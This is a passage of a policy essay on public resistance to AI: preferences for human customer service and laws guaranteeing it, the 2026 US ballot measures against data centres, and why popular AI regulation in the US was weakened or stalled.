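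In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada ran online experiments in which paid participants could go straight to a human agent or first try a chatbot that might fail and pass them on. People used the chatbot more when it performed better, but less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. For example, if a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves 70% of problems, and everyone else must then wait 8 minutes for a person, the chatbot route takes 4.4 minutes on average. Someone who chooses the 8-minute queue instead waits 3.6 minutes longer on average to avoid the chatbot.

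Some people will therefore wait for a human. But much of the reluctance to use a chatbot came from the risk of needing a human afterwards anyway, and distrust of software made it worse. The reluctance due to that risk should weaken as chatbots solve more problems without passing customers on.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) found a dislike of machines that had little to do with performance. The study randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Customers who weren't told they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those called by skilled salespeople. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The effect is very large, although hanging up on a sales call is much easier than leaving a bank.

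More recent evidence suggests that people may prefer AI in some settings. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Among those who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose an AI voice agent over a human recruiter. Applicants aren't customers, and they may have wanted to avoid a nerve-racking conversation with a person, but most chose the AI even with a lot at stake.

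None of these experiments measured how much extra people would pay to be served by a human, and shops rarely give them the chance to show it. If a cashier costs £15 an hour and serves 20 shoppers in that time, the supermarket pays 75p in wages per shopper. Since prices are the same at staffed and self-service tills, shoppers don't have to decide whether a cashier is worth 75p to them.

### Laws that guarantee a human

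Spain has made the preference for human service a legal right. Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), forbids companies from making answering machines or similar systems the only way to reach them. Customers dealing with a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services, according to KPMG (2026).

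The law covers utilities, passenger transport, postal services, telecommunications and finance, although existing rules for finance and telecommunications take precedence. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, an annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law still applies if a company moves its call centre abroad or hires a contractor to run it, and the company must prove in any dispute that it complied.

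Companies must ensure that 95% of requests for a person "are attended, on average, in under three minutes". This could mean that 95% of callers wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among those 95% is under three minutes. Under either reading, a company can't claim to offer a human while routinely leaving callers on hold for an hour.

The right to speak to a person protects access to a person more than it protects jobs. If a company gets 10,000 calls a day and 40% of callers ask for a person, it needs enough staff for 4,000 calls. If a better chatbot reduces that share to 10%, the company needs staff for only 1,000 calls and still obeys the law. The person who answers may also be reading out a decision made by software.

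A European Union directive gives consumers a narrower right when they buy financial services at a distance. If the company uses chatbots or similar tools, they can ask for a person before signing a contract. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026.

In the United States, a general federal right of this kind is still only a proposal. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. It would also penalize companies that move call-centre work abroad, which was the main target of earlier bills that Congress never passed.

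### Where customers have little power

Customers can refuse only the automation they notice. They can recognize a chatbot that announces itself, but they may not notice that an insurer used software to assess their claim if a person sends the letter. The experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that companies have a strong financial reason to hide automation when customers dislike it, because the same chatbot sold far more when customers didn't know what it was. A duty to disclose automation could therefore give customers more power than a right to deal with a human, since customers who don't know a service is automated won't know to ask for one.

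Many customers also can't easily leave. A household usually can't choose its water company, and changing banks takes more effort than most people will make over an irritating phone call. Shoppers who dislike self-checkouts can go to Booths if they live near one, but moving from Tesco to Sainsbury's won't help them because both use self-checkouts.

Competition can make this worse. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova cites, 64% said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. If rivals automate at the same time for that reason, customers lose the option of human service before they have had much chance to choose it.

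A few companies can still profit by offering human service to people who will pay for it, as long as enough customers have wages to spend. That would preserve some jobs in more expensive shops and banks, while machines served everyone else.

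## The revolt against data centres and the 2026 US elections

Residents can easily see a data centre on the edge of town, whereas customers often don't notice when a company hands a decision to software. Data centres are warehouses full of computers, and the largest, called hyperscale, train AI systems and run them for millions of users. In 2025 and 2026 Americans campaigned against data centres town by town. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40.

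### Why a town can stop a data centre

A developer needs several permissions to build a data centre, whereas an employer can usually start using a chatbot without asking the town council. The land must be zoned for it. A proposed $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, depended on the city rezoning four parcels from rural residential to light industrial, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Cooling the computers can take a lot of water. A utility also has to connect the site to the grid, and a big site needs an unusually large amount of power. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) describes an Amazon project in Ohio that would draw 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers also tend to ask for tax breaks, which councils and legislatures can refuse.

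A town has most of its leverage before construction starts, unlike workers, who can use hold-up afterwards. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that a developer with final approval often has "vested rights" under state law, which can protect the project from later rules. So officials who want a data centre have a reason to hurry. In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners approved a $1 billion centre for Meta by an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

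Residents can't always force a vote. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive for a data centre wasn't open to a referendum, and campaigners in Joplin collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

### How the opposition grew

The best-known early counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition blocked six projects and delayed ten, worth $64 billion in total, between May 2024 and March 2025. Between March and June 2025, opposition blocked eight and delayed nine, worth $98 billion. The monthly value of affected projects rose more than fivefold, but WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that construction was also booming, so there was more to oppose. The totals also combine blocked and delayed projects. One of the largest, a $17 billion development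 near Atlanta, was only on hold during the county's 180-day moratorium.

The first sign that the issue could matter in a statewide election also came from Georgia. In November 2025 Democrats ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. After six increases in two years, bills averaged $175 a month. Residents could see the data centres, but these were only part of the reason electricity prices were rising across the country, according to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Utilities were also paying to modernize the grid and protect it against storms and wildfires.

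In early April 2026, Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, listed only five data-centre measures for the whole year, in four states. In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban, and early results pointed to an easy win (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). By November, more than 500 jurisdictions had passed moratoriums or bans, according to Truthout (2026), a left-wing news site. That number is a weaker measure of how much construction they stopped than it seems, because a place can ban data centres that nobody has proposed to build there.

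### What voters decided in November

Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Many reports said that 40 of 41 restrictions passed, which isn't quite right. The 27 approved measures were five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums, two zoning measures, two requirements for voter approval, one demand for financial guarantees and two statements of opposition with no legal force. Seven of the 13 defeated measures were also purely advisory, so 31 of the 40 results changed or preserved a rule.

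Other sources gave different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tracker that listed 45 measures, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gave 47, and Truthout mentioned 13 states. Some of the variation comes from what each count includes. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reported that Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026, 47 of which had been voted on by 4 November. That fits Ballotpedia's figure of 41 for election day, since six votes came earlier and three were due in December. Ballotpedia's figure of 41 measures in ten states is the best to use, because it is broken down by type of measure and the parts add up.

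No state banned data centres that day, though some coverage suggested otherwise. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) continued "All Voted to Ban Them", and an article in The Conversation referred to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio". Ohio had 21 local measures in 18 communities, and 11 of the measures were bans. A proposed statewide ban needed 413,487 signatures by July to reach the Ohio ballot and didn't qualify.

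The margins were still wide. Restrictions won 77% of the roughly 266,000 votes tallied by Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. Heavily Republican Edgewater, Florida, and heavily Democratic Alhambra, California, both banned data centres by large majorities. In Trenton, 80% voted for the ban even though the project's supporters had promised residents a year without the city's general property tax and 30% off YMCA memberships.

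More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so these towns were not a random sample and tended to be places where opponents had already organized. The Ohio bans won about 73% on average. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University, a much smaller majority of adults, 55%, opposed data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

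The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where roughly three-quarters of voters rejected a proposal for extra review of large industrial projects. Construction of a data centre there had begun less than a month after residents heard about it in 2025. With the building under way, the town had more to lose than to gain from a fight. The Straits Times' *US midterms* quotes a councilman who feared the developer would respond to the measure by taking the site out of the city, along with its tax revenue.

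### Did the issue decide the bigger races?

Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won some of the most prominent races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, beat Governor Greg Abbott to win an office no Democrat had held for more than 30 years. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Amy Acton in Ohio, who had both endorsed some form of moratorium, also won. Sherrod Brown took an Ohio Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers" in his advertisements.

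*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The combined 56% is less decisive than it sounds, because voters could call as many issues important as they liked. In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. President Trump's approval stood at 38%, and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake.

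Democrats were also winning nearly everywhere. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* puts their new totals at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, after the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who backed a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. But that count leaves out the candidates who backed one and lost. A useful study would compare Democrats who made an issue of data centres with similar Democrats who didn't.

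The survey in The Conversation found that 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. They still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, the survey had only 1,000 respondents and took place in August, and some people may have picked up their view of data centres from a candidate they already liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still predominantly voted Republican.

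The issue probably mattered most where a candidate was closely tied to a particular project or policy. In southern New Jersey, the Republican congressman Jeff Van Drew had supported a data centre that hundreds of residents turned out to oppose. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, although he had withdrawn his public support for the project by then. In Ohio, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo. The memo is better evidence than a victory speech, because the committee wanted Husted to win. Brown beat him by 50% to 45.1%, so the issue would account for the whole margin if it moved about one voter in forty from Husted to Brown. That is quite possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

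Texas is a weaker case. Abbott called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then turned against data centres as the election approached. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier change of mind would have helped Abbott but doubted it would have saved him.

### The Texas pause and the weeks after the vote

After changing his mind, Abbott introduced a pause in August 2026. Slade and colleagues describe it as a halt to new grid connections for data centres while the state audited its power supply, while Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a halt to new permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits during the pause, and the state then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and promised a real one. After her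 victory she repeated a pledge to pursue legislation, but she and the new governors of Ohio and Georgia don't take office until January 2027.

The terms of a moratorium may matter more than its name. Acton's version is conditional. Companies would have to pay all their utility costs and employ only union labour, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the failed Ohio petition, has asked legislators for a 12-month moratorium before the new officials arrive. It is also trying to get a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts.

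The votes had a limited or unclear effect on projects already under way. Ohio projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Piqua's voters banned large data centres and removed three commissioners, including the mayor, but the city said it didn't know whether the ban affected Meta's project. Trenton's ban stopped the city from annexing land for Amazon's 1,000-megawatt centre and put a 250-megawatt one already under construction in doubt.

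Urbana's case shows that refusing a project late can be expensive. The developer Thor Equities sued the city in June, saying that new zoning rules and a moratorium had disqualified a project it had already proposed. Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle and let it build. If Urbana keeps fighting the suit, it could owe more than $100 million in damages. The council postponed its decision for a third time on election night, while voters were approving a ban.

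Companies responded mainly with promises. Amazon said it was "disappointed" by a ban in Sunbury, where it had proposed a $2 billion project, as Hafeez reported in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*. Google said it would stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Several data-centre companies backed a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for their own power, use less water and be more open about their plans. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said there were now "a lot of questions" about Ohio's attractiveness. But WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that at the end of November he still hoped to persuade towns to remove their bans, and spoke as if Ohio could still avoid losing developers to other states.

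More votes were scheduled for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on the 1st on up to $55 billion of bonds for a single data-centre campus, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on the 15th on a data-centre ban.

### Does blocking a building slow the use of AI?

The November measures limited where and on what terms companies could build data centres, but did not restrict the use of AI. A town that bans data centres can still have a hospital that ranks patients with AI and a council that drafts its rules with it, since the computing can happen hundreds of miles away. If companies just built the data centres elsewhere, the opposition would not slow gradual disempowerment.

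Construction limits may still matter, because AI needs computing power every time it does a task. If there is less of it than companies want, they have to pay more or use less, and as Leicht observed, chips that serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. Town bans may be too small to cause a shortage, but state moratoriums might be large enough. GLJ Research estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to Reuters, as relayed by the Free Press Journal. Other states would struggle to make up for a long halt there quickly, because they would need to find the land and the power, and some of their voters don't want data centres either.

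Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent for opponents of data centres. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* points out that public protest helped to slow its adoption. Reactors, like data centres, are big, visible and dependent on permits. But people who stopped a reactor didn't use less electricity, because they got it from coal or gas instead. Protesters could be content with that, since they objected to the reactor itself. Blocking a data centre achieves nothing for people who object to what the computers do if the same work moves to another site.

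The case against construction limits is mostly about price. In an invented example, a clerk costs $25 an hour, and AI can do an hour of the clerk's routine work with $2 of computing. If blocked construction doubled the price of computing, the AI would cost $4 and the employer would still replace the clerk. Harder work might need $20 of computing for each hour it saves. At double the price, that would be $40, and the employer would keep the clerk. If better software and chips then halved the cost every year, the AI would be cheaper than the clerk again in about eight months.

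So a shortage of computing would protect only the work that AI can barely do economically, and only briefly unless the shortage kept getting worse. It would give the least protection to the decisions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because scoring a benefit claim or suggesting a clause for a bill takes little computing. Doubling the price would hardly matter to an agency that wants the software.

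According to advice for investors in National Law Review, existing data centres may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. Analysts quoted by Reuters thought tighter regulation was more likely than broad bans, and that projects might move to other states. Companies could also build smaller centres. The usual limit in the Midwest is 25 megawatts, which is enough to run trained models but probably not to train the largest new ones.

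That last difference gives the opponents of data centres their best remaining argument. Training the most capable models takes very large sites, the kind that towns refuse. Delaying these sites would delay the systems that could take over work people still do, and would give unions and legislatures more time. The amount of extra time depends on sites that local votes may never affect. In August OpenAI said it had secured 8 gigawatts at a campus in southern Ohio, eight times the size of the Amazon project that Trenton turned away. The US Department of Energy is a partner in the development, and the first capacity is due in 2028.

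How long opponents would hold out also depends on what they want. In a survey reported in The Conversation, people explained their opposition in their own words: 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its makers, and 10% utility costs. Respondents may have given only the first reasons that came to mind, and CBS News found that those who think AI does more harm than good are the ones who oppose data centres. But most of the complaints people volunteered were about the buildings themselves, and a developer could address many of them with quieter fans, its own power supply and a site further from houses.

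Some politicians want to go further. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor" and asked for the heads of AI companies to testify before Congress. If the new officials turn anger about data centres into rules on how employers and agencies use AI, the campaign could slow delegation even in places where it didn't block any data centres. Acton's conditions for Ohio cover who pays for the electricity and who does the construction work, but they wouldn't restrict what a company runs on its computers.

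## Why popular AI rules often do not become law

A town can vote down a data centre, but a rule on how companies build or use AI usually has to get through a legislature and past a governor or president. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want such rules, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and several of the best-known state laws were much weaker than the original bills.

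### What people tell pollsters

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent AI users. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In February, the figures were 63% and 2% among the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

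It is easy to say yes to a question like this when it mentions no trade-off, so some pollsters have added one. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules that protect data and make AI safe, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". 80% said it should, and 9% preferred faster development even if that meant fewer rules. Support was higher than in Navigator's poll, probably because keeping rules sounds less drastic than adding them.

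Mentioning China doesn't change public opinion much either. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters supported stricter rules after being told that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

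But few people want to stop AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted AI development to slow down.

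In these questions, the downside was less progress for the country. Respondents did not have to consider giving up anything of their own, such as a cheaper service or a tool they use at work.

Support looks much weaker when people have to choose between AI and other issues. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation, 44% jobs and 41% health care. A legislator who votes against a popular AI rule will therefore annoy many people, but most of them care more about other issues.

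People who do care may not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively".

### How state bills became weaker

California's SB 1047 would have made companies that train the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and stay able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

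In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill than SB 1047 by the same California state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to hire auditors or to be able to shut a model down.

New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act much closer to California's law. Even so, Transformer's *What Alex Bores'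 defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the act as relatively strong for a transparency bill.

Colorado's 2024 act dealt more directly with the loss of human decision-making that worries Kulveit and colleagues. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required companies to guard against discrimination by these systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but Polis had doubted the original act since he signed it.

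Some states have passed AI laws over the industry's objections. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade association, the CCIA, had asked him to veto it. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That is about one in nine, but most bills on any subject fail, so the count doesn't show that AI bills fail unusually often.

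The California and New York bills lost provisions before they became law, and the laws fall short of what most Americans say they want. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July poll of 1,690 adults in which 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results, 89% wanted independent review before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Both laws provide a version of the disclosure rule, but neither lets a regulator block a release.

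### Attempts to overrule the states

The industry and the White House have also failed to get the federal law they want, which would stop states from regulating AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that a second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed, and that Republican leaders then considered adding it to a children's online safety package.

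In December 2025, President Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already preempted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

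The White House also gave Congress a framework for AI legislation in March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the framework would leave states some powers, including enforcing general consumer protection laws and allowing local decisions about where data centres go. But states couldn't regulate how companies develop AI, or "unduly burden" its use for anything that would be lawful without AI.

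That last phrase could matter more for delegation than the rest of the framework. An employer can lawfully dismiss a worker without using AI. A state law that forbids dismissal by software alone, like the one Newsom signed, restricts the use of AI for a lawful act, so a company could argue that the law is an undue burden. Congress would have to define the phrase and has not yet done so.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord takes the place of a law, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

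### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

Most federal bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a majority in the House, and the president's signature. Opponents can block a bill at any one of these stages. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) makes this argument about industry lobbying, but the same argument helps explain why preemption keeps failing.

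Popular AI rules will still be hard to pass after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Some of the majority party's incoming House committee leaders have also lobbied against a single panel on AI because it would take over part of their own work.

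The leading House bill shows how hard it is to build a coalition. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. After the elections Trahan began rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December. The rewrite should appeal to the new House majority, but it gives up what Republicans and the industry wanted from the bill.

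A stalemate favours delegation in practice, even though it leaves companies without preemption as well as the public without federal rules. An agency or employer generally doesn't need a new law to start using AI, but people who want to stop it often do.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation that doesn't depend on voting rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied disputes over hostile takeovers and executive pay in several rich countries. He found that managers usually got their way on technical matters that voters ignored, because politicians and reporters relied on managers' expertise and because informal committees settled much of the detail. This advantage shrank when an issue became prominent, since politicians then had a reason to defy business.

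The public follows some parts of AI legislation more closely than others. The 99 to 1 vote drew attention because a senator could easily explain a vote against cancelling every state's rules for ten years. The amendments to the RAISE Act drew less, and few voters could say what the maximum fine was before or after them. The effect of the FRONTIER Act may also depend on details that get little attention, such as how courts read the word "developer" or who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had withdrawn his own safety bill earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it.

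### The AI industry's campaign money

Leading the Future, the main political committee favoring light AI regulation, receives most of its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its strategy fits Culpepper's account closely. Its advertisements discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity and may not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

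The industry wasn't united, however. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First, which supports stricter rules, had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

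Those win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its largest general-election expense was more than $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Both groups had mostly withdrawn by the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

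Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. The group spent about $8 million against him, and he lost 39% to 35%. But Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the retiring congressman and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Lasher might well have won without Leading the Future's spending. In his victory speech, he promised not to take his cues from either side's AI companies.

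The money may work mainly by frightening legislators who are watching. This effect is hard to measure because bills that legislators are too afraid to introduce leave no record. The effect seems to have weakened during 2026. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, although the group had spent over $2 million on advertising to support him in Florida's race for governor.

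### Does public opinion predict policy?

The best-known evidence that American policy ignores ordinary voters comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Then they compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and with the positions of major interest groups. Once they accounted for the views of high earners and the positions of interest groups, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no detectable effect on whether a change was adopted.

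Middle-income and affluent people mostly wanted the same things. Their views had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Omar Bashir showed in a 2015 reanalysis that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that its method could miss real influence by average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those.

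So the study is weak evidence that the rich are overruling everyone else on AI, especially since support for regulation seems broad. It is better evidence that popular proposals on many subjects fail because the American system protects whatever is already in place. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. A proposal that was popular in mid-2025 would still count as adopted if Congress passed it in mid-2029, and four years is a long time to wait for a rule on AI.

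### Has the backlash started?

Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that Americans were anxious about AI but hadn't yet turned against it politically. He defined a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies as well as hostile feelings. He noted in May that no more than 1% of respondents in a Fox News poll had named AI as the country's most important issue. State bills on AI and work were modest, and the parties disagreed once pollsters asked about specific policies. Hall predicted that the real backlash would come if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. He admitted that this number was speculative, but based it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could decide a close election.

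Six months later, voters in ten states were restricting data centres, a concrete and punitive demand. Hall had partly anticipated this. He thought the opposition to data centres might have more to do with local dislike of new buildings than with AI, and the reasons opponents gave partly support him. But his claim that politicians weren't turning hostility into an agenda no longer holds for data centres, or for driverless cars in New York.

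It holds up better for AI in offices and government agencies. Hall expected mass job losses to lead people to demand bans on AI in whole sectors and workers' consent to automation. The FRONTIER Act is much weaker and would require safety plans, audits and incident reports. The first real test may come in the states, where Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments.

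### What other countries' politicians talk about

The American obstacles can't be the whole explanation, because politicians elsewhere aren't rushing to restrict AI at work either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified the speeches that connected AI with work and classified what each speaker proposed. Its judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in about 98% of the cases checked.

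Only 5,317 speeches qualified, or roughly one in 285. Among the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were investment in AI or help in adopting it, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, and 20.6% were training. Compensation for people who lose out made up just 2.3%. Many of these countries have fewer veto points than the United States, so a government that wanted to restrict AI could do so more easily. Most of the parties that might form one want more of it. (The European Union did pass a broad AI law, but has since delayed parts of it.)

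The radical left was the only party family whose main response to AI was regulation. Greens were evenly divided, and social democrats leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties, which often do well among workers exposed to automation, talked about AI much as conservatives and liberals did. Many of these workers vote for parties that have so far offered little support for restrictions.

In the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, even after the study controlled for ideology, country and year. The study didn't follow the same parties into office, so it can't show whether governing changes a party's position. Speeches are also an imperfect guide to what parties would do, and these end before the American elections. But if governing does change positions, the new Democratic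 governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia may find it harder to refuse AI investment than it was to campaign against it in 2026.

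## Why anger gathers around lost jobs and not around delegated decisions

When a company replaces an employee with software, the employee loses a wage on a particular day, and colleagues know about it. A manager who relies on software a little more each month may lose nothing that anyone could identify. Suppose an official rejected the software's advice on 30 of every 100 benefit claims last year and on 5 this year. Most of his judgement has passed to the software, but he still has his job, and the claimants' letters still look the same.

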